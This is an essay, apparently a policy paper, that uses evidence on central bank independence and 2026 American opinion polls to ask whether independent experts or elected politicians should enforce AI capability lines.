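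An earlier working paper with the same title, *Bureaucrats or Politicians?* (Alesina and Tabellini, 2004), covers more kinds of task. Its case for officials is strongest where promises are hard to keep and where organized interests have a lot at stake, provided the legal system keeps corruption in check. Politicians do better where the public's preferences may change, or where a decision has to fit with other policies and the losers need compensation. The paper's example is foreign policy, where American preferences changed greatly after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

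AI capability lines have features from both lists. The work is technical and the companies have enormous stakes, which favours officials. But public attitudes are still forming, and restrictions on AI affect trade and defence, which favours politicians. The model provides no way to weigh these features against each other.

It does suggest that politicians will often delegate for the wrong reasons. They keep tasks that help them reward supporters and hand over risky ones so that somebody else takes the blame. A legislature's eagerness to make an expert body responsible for AI risk is therefore weak evidence that the body should be.

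### Blinder's tax authority

If commitment justifies independence, it might justify it in many areas of policy. Kydland and Prescott also gave the example of patents. Once an invention exists, society would gain by letting everyone copy it, but inventors who expected that would have less reason to invent. Money and Banking's *Time Consistency* describes the same problem in tax policy and bank regulation.

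Blinder came to the problem while publicly defending the central bank's independence on the grounds that monetary policy is technical, takes a long time to work and has costs that come before its benefits. It occurred to Blinder that all of this is also true of tax policy, which Congress keeps for itself. Blinder therefore asked whether other policies should become more like monetary policy, though the comparison could also be a reason to end the central bank's independence. Blinder sketched an independent tax authority "without necessarily advocating such a change".

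Congress would set the authority's basic goals, such as whether to tax income or consumption, whether to favour saving or home ownership, and how much to redistribute. Presidential appointees with fixed terms would then work out the details and publish their reasoning. Blinder thought this might even make politicians more accountable, because they would have to state aims now buried in the tax code.

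Tucker accepts that commitment problems occur in every part of government, so he denies that having one is enough to justify an independent agency. His separate criterion, that such agencies should not make big choices about distribution or values, rules out most of Blinder's candidates for delegation. His argument therefore depends heavily on the criterion that other scholars dispute most.

Tucker also makes an argument specific to central banks. A government that controls the money supply can use inflation to raise revenue that the legislature never approved, so keeping this power from ministers protects parliament. AI could raise a similar worry, since a president who can pull any model off the market has leverage over the companies that make them. But this is an argument against leaving the power with the executive alone, and a statute with court review might address it as well as an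 independent agency would.

### Samuelson's principle

The economist Paul Samuelson told the US Congress in 1964 that American democracy had no place for a truly independent central bank, answerable only to its own discretion. Van 't Klooster generalizes this into "Samuelson's principle", that elected governments must ultimately be able to hold unelected experts accountable and reverse their decisions.

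The political theorist Leah Downey has recently given this objection a fuller democratic basis. Just Money's *Current Scholarship* presents her book *Our Money* as a case against central bank independence and for the legislature's continuing power to decide who creates money and on what terms. On this view, explaining a decision to citizens is different from letting them make it. The Federal Reserve toured the United States in 2019 to consult the public on its strategy, but it alone decided what to change. An expert body can consult widely, give good reasons and publish all its documents without giving citizens any way to steer it.

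Blinder compares delegation to Ulysses, who had himself tied to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. But Ulysses bound only himself, while a legislature that creates an independent agency also binds voters who were too young to take part and governments that campaigned against the policy. These people may simply disagree about what the policy should be, rather than giving in to temptation.

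Pino (2025), in *Should Politicians Control the Money Supply?*, praises Downey's book as original but is not persuaded by it, and points out that every developed country has made monetary policy more independent of politics over time. This trend shows that governments have found independence useful, but it does not answer a complaint about who ought to hold power, because independence can be useful to governments by sparing them responsibility.

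Van 't Klooster replies to Samuelson that there are too few elected officials to make every political choice, and that many of them rightly want help with matters they don't understand. Applied strictly, the principle would also rule out independent competition authorities and financial supervisors. Above all, it would stop voters from choosing delegation even when they wanted it. Whether to have an independent central bank is itself a political question, so van 't Klooster would leave it to elected governments, which must show that the improvement in policy is worth the loss of control.

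This shows that political choices can sometimes be delegated, but it doesn't make delegation easy to justify. Van 't Klooster presumes that elected governments should decide. Elections give them a mandate to act when citizens disagree about morals, parties bring them information from many parts of society, and the need to win re-election forces them to consider people's interests. Van 't Klooster also believes central banks in their present form no longer meet the test, because since 2008 they have taken on goals and instruments that the original justification didn't cover.

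The principle also conflicts with the argument from commitment. If a minister can reverse an interest rate decision the next morning, people will expect the minister's 5% inflation, not the central bank's 2%. But if nobody can ever reverse it, voters have permanently lost control. Under Blinder's compromise, the legislature can take back the delegated power at any time, but elected politicians should reverse the agency's individual decisions only in extreme circumstances. A commitment only has to be hard enough to break that politicians won't do so for a short-term gain, and requiring a public vote in the legislature may be enough.

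### Do capability lines have the same problem?

A government that promises to hold back dangerous models faces much the same problem as the government with the flood plain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new model is worth 10 to society but would cause an expected harm of 6 if released without safeguards. The developer can build the safeguards during training at a cost of 2. If it doesn't, holding the model back until they are ready means a loss of 7.

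Once the unprotected model exists, releasing it is worth 10 − 6 = 4 and waiting is worth 10 − 7 = 3. A regulator that chooses the best option at that moment will allow the release. A developer that expects this has no commercial reason to spend 2 on safeguards. If the developer believed the regulator would insist on waiting, it would spend the 2 to avoid a much longer delay, and society would get 8.

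Developers have loosened their own commitments as those commitments became harder to keep. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, promised to pause training or delay release if its models became too capable for its safety measures. In May 2025, about a week before releasing Claude Opus 4, its first model under a stricter level of protection, Anthropic narrowed that level's security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. In February 2026 it dropped its promise to pause unilaterally. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME that stopping would not help anyone while competitors continued.

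OpenAI had written a similar exception into its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements. It says it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

A company can have good reason to revise a capability line. Companies learn which tests work, and a line drawn in 2023 could easily have been in the wrong place. Time inconsistency is the better explanation when the reason for the change was foreseeable from the start. Anyone could have predicted in 2023 that rivals would keep going and that a pause would be expensive. It was harder to predict that the United States would still have no federal licensing law in 2026, so Anthropic's change of policy was probably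 partly time inconsistency and partly a response to circumstances it hadn't foreseen.

These cases involve companies, so they support taking the final decision away from developers but are weaker evidence about whether elected governments would also give way. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses such as hiring, but those rules are not capability lines, and the Commission said technical standards weren't ready. The American government lifted its restrictions on Fable 5 after 18 days, but it had never announced a capability line, and by then Anthropic had added a new filter.

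The Fable 5 episode also suggests that political pressure can push in either direction, whereas in the inflation model the policymaker is always tempted to create too much inflation. A government facing an AI scare may hastily restrict a harmless model, and a few months later, with an election near and companies complaining, it may allow a dangerous one. Insulating the regulator from political pressure could help with both mistakes. Choosing an especially cautious regulator, as Rogoff's argument might suggest, would help keep dangerous models from being allowed but would make restrictions on harmless ones more common.

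The comparison with inflation fails because the gains from giving in are different. When everyone expects 5% inflation, delivering it produces no extra output, so a country gives up nothing by committing to low inflation. A developer that releases a model past the line wins customers even if everybody expected the release, and a government that allows it may gain tax revenue or a military advantage. These gains come partly at the expense of rivals who held back.

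An independent national agency can solve only part of this competition problem. It can bind every company in its own market, so that none loses business to a domestic rival by being careful, but it cannot bind foreign governments. If a foreign rival releases an equally dangerous model, the country that kept its promise has held back its own companies and may have reduced the danger only a little. A government that expects this has a reason other than weak will to relax the line, and its voters might agree. Keeping the promise would then depend on an agreement with the rival that both sides could verify.

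An AI regulator would also find it harder than a central bank to build a reputation. Central banks decide on interest rates several times a year, and a bank that lets inflation rise can recover the public's trust later. A regulator may face only a few decisions about the most dangerous capabilities, and one wrong release could do permanent damage, particularly if others can copy the model. The regulator would have to earn its credibility beforehand, through decisions about less dangerous capabilities.

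Within one country, the argument from commitment is strongest when a valuable model reaches a capability line that the legislature has already approved. Officials must then declare that the model has crossed the line and order the consequence, while the developer and its customers have strong reasons to ask for an exception. The argument does not support letting the same officials decide how much risk society should accept, because a commitment can only bind them to an aim that somebody else has already chosen.

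## What the record of independent central banks shows

If commitment is the reason to insulate officials, countries with more independent central banks should have lower inflation. Economists have tested this since the 1980s. On balance the evidence supports it, but the effect of legal independence is smaller and less certain than the early studies suggested.

### Scoring independence

Researchers first have to score each central bank's statute. The 1991 scale by Grilli, Masciandaro and Tabellini gives one point for each answer that indicates independence, across 15 questions. Eight concern political independence, such as whether someone other than the government appoints the governor and whether the term is longer than five years. Seven concern economic independence, mostly how easily the government can borrow from the bank. The US Federal Reserve scored 5 out of 8 for political independence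 and 7 out of 7 for economic independence.

Alesina and Summers (1993), in *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance*, converted these totals to a four-point scale and averaged them with an older index. The Federal Reserve's 12 points became a 4, the older index gave it a 3, and so its final score was 3.5. They then plotted the scores of 16 rich countries against economic results from 1955 to 1988. Seven of the countries show the pattern:

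| Country | Independence (1 to 4) | Average inflation, 1955–88 |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 4 | 3.0% |
| Switzerland | 4 | 3.2% |
| United States | 3.5 | 4.1% |
| Japan | 2.5 | 4.9% |
| Belgium | 2 | 4.1% |
| Spain | 1.5 | 8.5% |
| New Zealand | 1 | 7.6% |

Countries with more independent central banks had lower and steadier inflation. Alesina and Summers found no relationship between independence and growth or unemployment, so low inflation did not appear to require slower growth or higher unemployment. Issing (2026), in *Independence of the central bank*, credits findings like these with persuading many governments to make their central banks independent around 1990. The St. Louis Fed's *Central Bank Independence and Inflation* counts no strongly independent central banks among 21 advanced economies in the 1980s, and 13 among 26 in 2003.

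The evidence was thin for such a large change. *Central Bank Independence and Economic Performance*, a 2007 Congressional Research Service review for the US Congress, criticizes the 1993 study for relying on scatter plots without controlling for other causes of inflation. The 1993 study's data also included the years before the early 1970s, when most of these countries had fixed exchange rates and their central banks had little freedom to choose an inflation rate.

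Later studies that controlled for other causes had conflicting results. The economist Jeffrey Fuhrer found in 1997 that the effect of independence on inflation was not statistically significant once he controlled for other economic conditions. In the same year, Campillo and Miron still found a large effect in 18 rich countries between 1973 and 1994.

The scores are open to dispute. Japan got 3 out of 4 on the older index that Alesina and Summers used, but Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti, who scored 16 features of each bank's law, gave Japan 0.18 out of 1, one of the lowest scores among rich countries. Eijffinger and de Haan, in *Central Bank Independence and Accountability*, still find striking differences between current indexes for some central banks.

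The Congressional Research Service also noted that one part of the scores, limits on lending to the government, accounted for most of the results. These limits predicted low inflation in several studies, while rules that shield the bank's leaders from politicians made almost no measurable difference. This is a problem for anyone who wants to copy central banks in another field, because they usually want to copy the rules that shield leaders.

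### Do independent banks cause low inflation?

A country whose citizens hate inflation may both create an independent central bank and keep inflation low by other means. Alesina and Summers acknowledged this possibility, citing Germany, where the memory of hyperinflation may have made the public want an independent bank. They thought it reasonable to ignore the problem because central bank laws had hardly changed during the years they studied. But a stable public attitude could explain both the stable laws and the low inflation.

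Posen (1995), in *Declarations Are Not Enough*, proposed that the banks and other financial firms were behind both. They usually dislike inflation, and they lobby to protect a central bank that fights it. Posen measured how effective this lobby was likely to be in each country:

Opposition to inflation = universal banking + separate supervision + federalism − party fragmentation

A country gets one point if its banks can combine lending with securities or insurance, because the industry is then more united. It gets a second if the central bank does not supervise banks, because supervision is a source of conflict between them. It gets a third if the country is a federation, because federations favour lobbies organized nationwide. Party fragmentation is the probability that two randomly chosen legislators belong to different parties.

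Posen applied this to 17 rich countries over four decades. A typical (one standard deviation) increase in the index was associated with inflation about 1.3 percentage points lower. After controlling for the index, legal independence did not help predict inflation.

This is a serious challenge, but it doesn't show that independence is useless. Posen's estimates are imprecise enough that a typical difference in legal independence could still have lowered inflation by almost a percentage point. The index is also rough. Its highest score, 2.81 for Belgium in the 1980s, implies that two Belgian legislators picked at random would have belonged to different parties at most 19% of the time, although more than ten parties sat in the parliament. Keeping supervision out of the central bank is also partly a matter of the bank's design, and Grilli and colleagues counted it as a form of independence.

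Posen concluded that independence works if a powerful group is ready to defend it. He also pointed to evidence that reducing inflation causes at least as much unemployment in countries with independent central banks as elsewhere. This is a problem for the theory of commitment, which predicts that people who trust the bank will adjust their wages and prices sooner.

A better test is to follow countries before and after they change their laws. Jung, Romelli and Farvaque did this for 155 countries from 1972 to 2023 in *Do central bank reforms lead to more monetary discipline?* They used Romelli's index, which applies 42 criteria and gives equal weight to six areas: the board, policymaking, objectives, lending to government, the bank's finances and its reporting duties. To reduce reverse causation, they relied on reforms that followed similar ones in neighbouring countries, since a neighbour's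 decision should not depend on a country's own inflation.

Reforms that increased independence reduced excess money growth (growth in the money supply beyond growth in real output) and brought inflation closer to its target. The full effect took about ten years. Jung and colleagues report that excess money growth fell by an average of 21% for each one-percentage-point rise in the index. That seems far too large an effect for such a small reform, and the figure more likely describes a move from the bottom of the scale to the top.

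One weakness of the method is that neighbouring countries often open up to trade or join a currency union at about the same time, and these changes can also lower inflation. *In Defense of Central Bank Independence against its Enthusiasts* (2024) credits globalization, new technology and some luck, as well as central banks, for the stability before 2008. Jung and colleagues themselves note that the correlation between independence and inflation appears to have weakened since then.

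### Independence on paper and in practice

Jung and colleagues found significant effects in democracies but not in autocracies. Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues (2008) offer an explanation in *When Does Policy Reform Work?* Politicians who face few constraints get around the new law, while countries with strong constraints probably didn't have very bad policy to begin with. Reform should therefore help most where constraints are moderate.

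Laws have continued to move towards independence. IMFS, a research institute in Frankfurt, reported in 2026 that there had been 35 cases of increased legal independence after 2016 and only 7 of reduced independence. But legal independence does not always prevent political influence in practice. A 2021 study by the economist Carola Binder found that about 10% of 118 central banks faced political pressure in an average year, including some with strong legal protection. *(In)dependent Central Banks*, by Ioannidou, Kokas and colleagues, found that appointments of governors became more political after major reforms. When politicians can no longer set policy themselves, they have more reason to care who is appointed to set it.

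*The Macroeconomic Consequences of Undermining Central Bank Independence* (Bolhuis, Mano and Thorell, 2026) studied 132 changes of governor in 28 economies between 2000 and 2024, using news reports to decide which were politically motivated. In countries where most changes were politically motivated, people expected long-term inflation about one percentage point above the target. Where almost all were, they expected it to be more than two points above. Legal independence scores showed no such relationship with expected inflation.

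After a political change was announced, interest rates fell, inflation rose and the economy grew faster for a while, which is the short-term gain that tempts politicians in the theory. When the new governor also held unorthodox views, expected long-term inflation rose by a percentage point more over two years than in comparable cases. Classifying the cases took judgment, and knowing what happened to inflation afterwards could have influenced it. Still, this is more direct evidence about political control than a comparison of statutes.

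Turkey is one of the countries in the sample. In March 2021 President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, who maintains that high interest rates cause inflation, dismissed the central bank's governor two days after the bank raised its main rate from 17% to 19%. He had now removed three governors in less than two years. In September the bank began cutting the rate, although inflation was already close to 20%, and by February 2023 the rate was down to 8.5%.

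Official inflation reached 85.5% in October 2022. By then, the lira had lost about 60% of its value against the dollar since the dismissal. Energy and food prices were rising around the world, but inflation in the euro area peaked at 10.6%. Turkey's economy nevertheless grew by more than 5% in 2022. After Erdoğan won re-election in May 2023, new officials began to raise the interest rate, which reached 50% in March 2024. Throughout this period, Turkish law gave the bank the power to choose its own instruments.

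### A bigger job after 2008

The early studies covered central banks that worked mainly by changing short-term interest rates. During the financial crisis, those rates fell almost to zero and central banks found other ways to support the economy. The Federal Reserve lent $85 billion to AIG, a failing insurer, and bought government and mortgage bonds. Its assets grew from about $0.9 trillion before the crisis to $4.5 trillion in 2015 and almost $9 trillion in 2022. The Bank of England took over the supervision of British banks in 2013, and the European Central Bank began supervising the euro area's largest banks in 2014.

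Deciding which firm to rescue or whose bonds to buy is closer to ordinary politics than setting one interest rate for everybody. Buying government bonds also looks a lot like lending to the government, and limits on such lending are the best-supported part of the independence scores. Posen (2010), in *When Central Banks Buy Bonds*, addressed the claim that these purchases inherently compromise independence. The subtitle, "Independence and the Power to Say No", suggests that whether the bank could have refused is a better test of independence than how much it bought.

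Lawrence Summers, who co-wrote the 1993 study, argued in 2017 that the case for independence had weakened. Inflation had been below target for years, so the main problem was no longer governments creating too much of it. He also argued that, with interest rates near zero, monetary policy needed to be coordinated with government borrowing. In a 2014 paper, he and his co-authors estimated that the US Treasury had cancelled about a third of the effect of the Federal Reserve's purchases of long-term bonds by selling more of them at the same time.

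Tucker agrees that central banks had taken on too much, but he wants to narrow their job and keep their independence. He would have legislators settle in advance what a central bank may buy and whom it may lend to, and leave the rest to elected governments. Low inflation is also weak evidence that independence is no longer needed, since independence may be part of the reason inflation is low.

Inflation then returned, peaking in 2022 at 9.1% in the United States and 11.1% in the United Kingdom, against a target of 2% in both countries. The Federal Reserve did not start raising rates until March 2022, when inflation was already above 8%. This answers Summers's point that high inflation was a problem of the past, but it shows that independent experts can make a large mistake without a politician forcing them to.

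Jacob Frenkel, a former governor of the Bank of Israel, blamed such delays on waiting for data, arguing at a 2026 conference that a bank which acts only once the figures have changed will always act late (第一财经, *全球央行独立性为何关键？*, 2026). In the central banks' defence, the pandemic and the war in Ukraine caused much of the inflation, and by 2024 it was close to target again without a deep recession. The next test may be public debt. In *Two words that worry global central bankers the most*, Irwin (2026) reported fears of "fiscal dominance", in which governments owe so much that central banks come under pressure to keep interest rates low.

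### What carries over to capability lines

AI capability lines share only some of the features of monetary policy that made it possible for central banks to succeed and for others to tell whether they had.

| Feature | Monetary policy | AI capability lines |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent data | Inflation figures every month | Frequent test results, but no record of the catastrophes that the line is meant to prevent |
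| One number | Inflation compared with a target | Many tests, with no agreed way to combine them |
| Reversible moves | A committee can undo a rate change at a later meeting | Officials can lift a restriction, but cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded |
| Outside experts | Economists everywhere work from the same public data | Outside testers need the developer's permission to study an unreleased model |
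| Comparison | Dozens of countries with different laws | Few regulators, and a model released in one country can cause harm in others |

In 2022 anyone could see that inflation was far above target, and central banks changed course within months. The officials in charge of a capability line could be just as wrong without anyone noticing. Frenkel's advice to act before the data arrive is even more important for capability lines, because the decisive evidence might be a disaster.

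The politics of AI regulation differ too. If Posen is right, central banks kept their independence partly because a rich, well-organized industry wanted low inflation. In AI, the best-organized industry makes its money by releasing models. Developers may support some rules, as Anthropic does, but a regulator that delays their most valuable products would need other allies, such as insurers, the security services or a worried public.

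The evidence on central banks also gives some guidance on which features to copy. It most consistently supports limits on lending to government, and Jung and colleagues found that clear objectives and rules for settling disputes with the government matter as well. There is less evidence for rules on appointments and tenure, perhaps because governments can get around them, as Turkey's did. A legislature might therefore achieve more with a firm rule, such as a ban on releasing any highly capable model before an outside test, than with long terms of office for the people who decide on exceptions.

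## Testing whether public preferences are settled

Protecting a regulator from politics is useful only if the regulator holds society to a goal the public wants. Tucker, in The Regulatory Review, describes independent agencies as a way for the people to commit to their own purposes. If the public never chose the goal, or has since abandoned it, the same protection lets officials overrule the public.

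Alesina and Tabellini accordingly prefer politicians where the public's preferences may change. Some invented numbers show the trade-off. Suppose that an insulated regulator gains society 4 by keeping a promise that politicians would break. If the public changes its mind, the regulator goes on enforcing a policy that people no longer want, and society loses 12 before the legislature rewrites the law. With p as the chance of such a change, insulation is worthwhile if

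4(1 − p) > 12p, or p < ¼

If the legislature could cut the loss from 12 to 4 by acting sooner, the limit on p would rise to ½. Overrides and renewal dates could allow this earlier correction, but how to design them is a separate question.

Knowing that a preference is settled also helps people judge a government's later actions. Ministers who want a regulator to relax a rule may be giving in to temptation or responding to voters who have changed their minds. If both parties' voters have supported the rule for years, temptation is the more likely explanation.

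### Why price stability passes

Tucker observes that nobody seriously calls for high and volatile inflation or more financial crises, whereas the constituency for environmental policy is "fractured". Money and Banking similarly treats price stability and a resilient financial system as lasting American preferences, but consumer protection in finance as politically contested. After the 2016 election, the president's budget director became acting head of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, and its policies changed sharply. Tucker, however, objects to the bureau mainly because its objectives are vague and it has a single policymaker.

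The contrast is a little unfair to environmental policy. Hardly anyone wants dirtier rivers either, but people disagree about how much to accept in higher prices or lost jobs to get clean ones. Price stability has an unusual advantage because most economists think low inflation does not reduce output or employment in the long run. The painful choices are therefore limited to bad years such as 2022, when central banks raised interest rates sharply to bring inflation down.

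Financial stability is a less clear case than Tucker suggests. Stricter rules for banks make crises rarer but can also make loans more expensive. Money and Banking points out that American law does not specify how much safety society wants, and that Congress could specify this by stating how often it would tolerate a major crisis.

### A test with four parts

Tucker's criterion requires preferences to be "reasonably stable" but includes no procedure for checking whether they are. One way to check is to divide the condition into four parts.

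| Part | Evidence that counts | Evidence that can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement across parties | Most voters in each major party give the same answer to a neutral question, and a new government keeps its predecessor's law | A national majority that comes mainly from one party |
| Stability over years | Pollsters get similar answers to an identical question through several elections | A surge of concern after an incident |
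| Survival of open debate | Support holds up after people have heard the best arguments against the aim | Agreement on a subject that few people have discussed |
| Agreement on what may be given up | People accept a stated cost | Support for an aim with no cost attached |

The test does not require unanimity, and any cut-off for "most voters" would be arbitrary. The fourth part is the hardest to pass and matters most to a regulator, whose work is largely imposing costs. Ordinary polls are reasonably good evidence on the first two parts but much weaker on the other two, because they usually record what people think before anyone has argued with them.

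### What American polls asked

In September 2026, several leaders of AI companies called for slower development, and President Trump rejected the idea. By then, pollsters were regularly asking about the pace of AI. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compared five national polls from the Economist/YouGov, AP-NORC (the Associated Press and a research centre at the University of Chicago), Quinnipiac University, CBS News/YouGov, and Fox News.

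| Poll in 2026 | Question | Sample | Too fast, or slow down or stop | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economist/YouGov, 2–5 October | Is AI "advancing too quickly or too slowly"? | 1,381 registered voters | 71% | 82% | 59% |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | Is AI technology in the US "developing too fast", not fast enough or about right? | 2,140 adults | 64% | 76% | 54% |
| Quinnipiac, 24–27 September | Should companies stop or slow down "developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated", keep the current pace or move faster? | 1,202 adults | 77% | Not published | Not published |
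| CBS News/YouGov, 16–18 September | What should companies do about "the speed of A.I. research and development"? | 2,051 adults | 55% | 68% | 41% |
| Fox News, 23–26 January | Is "the use of artificial intelligence" moving too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 1,005 registered voters | 59% | 64% | 54% |

CBS and Quinnipiac polled about a week apart and offered similar answers, yet their totals differ by 22 points, far more than sampling error would explain. Quinnipiac's wording gave a reason for slowing down and implied that the delay would end once someone had checked the systems, while CBS gave no reason. Only 12% of the CBS sample chose to stop development altogether, and CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that Americans wanted to slow AI but not stop it, whereas 30% of the Quinnipiac sample chose to stop.

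Answers also vary with the subject of the question. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, while 34% expected more good than harm. But in University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 45% agreed that AI in science and technology would make life better for the average person, and 35% agreed that it would make life worse.

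The answers a poll offers can have a similar effect. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports a February survey that offered "not sure" as an answer, and 16% chose it. Only 1% of the Fox sample had said they didn't know. About the same share in both polls thought AI was advancing too quickly, but 19% in Pew's and 33% in Fox's thought the pace was about right. Some people who seem content with the pace may therefore have no opinion.

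Poll results vary most on questions about extinction. In September, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) described a Politico poll of over 2,000 adults in which about two thirds saw at least a "moderate" chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity. A few months earlier, only 27% of 3,008 registered voters had called human extinction from AI likely, according to *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026). Public concern may have grown over the summer, but agreeing that there is a "moderate" chance AI could destroy humanity is also much easier than calling extinction "likely". Politicians could cite whichever result supported their position, whether they wanted strict limits or none.

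### Agreement, stability and debate

American voters of both parties agree on the broad aim of keeping AI under human control to a degree that is now rare. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that similar shares of Democrats and Republicans want the government to make this a high priority. About eight in ten adults call it extremely or very important. In three of the four polls that Hendrix could break down by party, a majority of Republicans said that AI was moving too fast. Matt Levendusky, a political scientist at the Annenberg Public Policy Center, called the relative lack of partisan division striking.

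The parties differ more in how strongly they feel. In September, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans considered the risks of AI "very serious", according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

People outside the United States also fear uncontrollable AI. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that 63% of 734 people surveyed in French-speaking Switzerland in 2025 were very or extremely concerned that AI might become too powerful or uncontrollable. But only about a tenth of the people who received the questionnaire answered it, and they may have been unusually interested in AI.

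There is less evidence of stability, since few pollsters have asked the same question for long. In 2023, many AI researchers and company leaders signed a statement whose core was that mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In July of that year, 70% of 1,001 US voters agreed with it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which gives this figure, also cites a 2024 survey of 273 Harvard undergraduates in which only about 40% agreed. High support in one national poll can therefore coexist with much lower support in a particular group, but the two groups are too different to show that support fell.

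More recent polls are a reason for caution. In a poll that ended on 1 June, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly (YouGov, 2026). By early October the Economist/YouGov figures were 82% and 59%, so the gap had grown from 5 points to 23. The October figures cover registered voters, which may account for part of the change. The overall share was 71% in both mid-May and October, so the national totals do not show the widening gap.

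Party politics is a plausible cause, since Trump had rejected a slowdown and Democrats had begun to campaign on it. Levendusky had said the public was waiting to see what politicians would do. If voters follow party leaders, bipartisan agreement could disappear as soon as the leaders disagree. This happened to American opinion on climate change, which divided the parties much less in the early 1990s than it does now.

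The public has also had little time to debate AI. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on AI, published a survey of 2,000 American adults that described their knowledge of the subject as "broad, but not deep". In Jain's poll, only 6% of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports a September 2026 poll of 1,502 registered voters in which AI came last among 13 issues. People can hold a firm view on something they rarely think about, but nobody can be confident that a view is firm until opponents have campaigned against it.

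Some questions also concern things that voters can hardly picture. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported that over half of US voters opposed companies building superintelligent systems, but a respondent might mean a machine that takes people's jobs, one that escapes human control, or both. When Quinnipiac asked people which worried them more, 52% chose humans using AI to do harm and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own. A regulator with a fixed budget would need to know which of these the public most wants it to prevent.

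### Disagreement about the price

Holding back a dangerous model can mean losing time, benefits such as new medicines, and an advantage over foreign rivals. Americans seem willing to accept a delay, at least in principle. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% opposed. But respondents were not told whether development would slow by two weeks or ten years, and it is hard to believe that 86% would support the requirement in both cases.

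Support falls when people have to weigh the benefits. In the Politico poll, 48% agreed that AI was advanced enough to justify a pause in development. Among people who had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024, 58% agreed, while 28% wanted to continue building powerful systems because of the possible benefits. Trump voters were almost evenly divided, at 44% to 40%, even though 60% of them saw at least a moderate risk to humanity.

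*China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports that the same poll also found Americans split on whether slowing down was acceptable if the country might fall behind China. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that, in the AP-NORC poll, Republicans gave more weight than Democrats to economic growth and to competing with countries like China, while Democrats gave more to the environment.

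A Fox News poll seems to contradict this, but it is weaker evidence of what people would give up than the Politico question, which made the sacrifice explicit. In the Fox poll, eight in ten voters preferred careful development that manages the risks, and two in ten preferred rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. Those who chose careful development did not have to accept that the United States would fall behind, and many may have assumed that it could be careful and still lead.

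None of these questions covered how large a chance of catastrophe people would accept in return for AI's benefits. A good answer would be hard to get, because people find it difficult to distinguish 1 in 10,000 from 1 in 1,000,000 and their answers can depend on the options a pollster lists. A more practical method is to describe a policy together with its drawbacks. AIPI, an advocacy group, surveyed 1,007 likely voters in June for its *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) and paired most of the policies with the strongest objection to each. The report says that researchers have rarely measured public preferences on AI oversight against such trade-offs.

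On present evidence, Americans broadly agree that government should prevent an AI catastrophe and that some delay is acceptable to achieve this. They do not agree on how much delay, or on what to do if a rival does not delay. The aim passes the first part of the test, and it is too early to say whether it passes the second and third. It fails the fourth, except perhaps for short delays.

### Who the public wants in charge

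People can also agree on an aim without agreeing on who should pursue it. When Fox asked voters who should oversee AI, 28% chose the technology industry, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. Another Fox question, which Balara (2026) reported in May, let voters rate each option separately. 54% said the industry should have a great deal of responsibility, 51% said the same of the federal government and 39% of the states. Many voters evidently want more than one of them involved, which the first question could not show because it asked for a single choice.

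People can consider a group responsible for AI without trusting it. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. In the AP-NORC sample, 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well, and the rest had no clear favourite. In the poll that Gold reported, voters in both parties wanted the American public, not Silicon Valley billionaires, to decide the future of AI. Alex Bores, a former congressional candidate whom the AI industry had campaigned against, launched the organization that commissioned that poll. Few people would choose the billionaires, so the result gives little indication of what form public control should take.

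Distrust of both companies and parties does not necessarily mean support for independent experts. The Swiss survey measured that support more directly by listing independent oversight bodies, such as expert committees, among the possible answers. Only 17% of respondents gave these bodies the main responsibility for governing AI, while 31% chose the Swiss government and 27% did not know. Universities and research institutes were the most trusted organizations in the same survey, so some respondents may trust experts to handle AI responsibly but still want the government to be in charge.

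### Citizens' assemblies

A citizens' assembly brings together ordinary people, chosen partly by lot, to hear evidence and debate a question for several days. It could test the third and fourth parts, since organizers can compare participants' views before and after they hear the arguments.

The Swiss survey was the first stage of such an assembly. Organizers wrote to 7,000 randomly selected addresses. Of the 734 people who replied, 177 were willing to take part, and the organizers used a weighted lottery to pick 40 with a suitable mix of ages, education and political views. The 40 met for four days in November 2025 and produced 20 proposals, including a federal AI office.

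The proposals fell under five headings: the role of the state, access and education, work, traceability, and responsible practices. None of the headings was about how much catastrophic risk to accept. The participants chose these subjects themselves, which suggests that the issue was not what they thought of first. Most people in the earlier survey had worried about uncontrollable AI, but preventing uncontrolled or dangerous AI received 21% of that survey's votes for national priorities, compared with 36% for protecting personal data.

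Other organizations have proposed further assemblies. Connected by Data's *Global citizen deliberation on artificial intelligence* sets out five possible designs, and the University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* presents recommendations from a one-day event with 99 participants. But the Edinburgh event was a "stakeholder assembly", and people with a professional interest in AI may not share the wider public's preferences.

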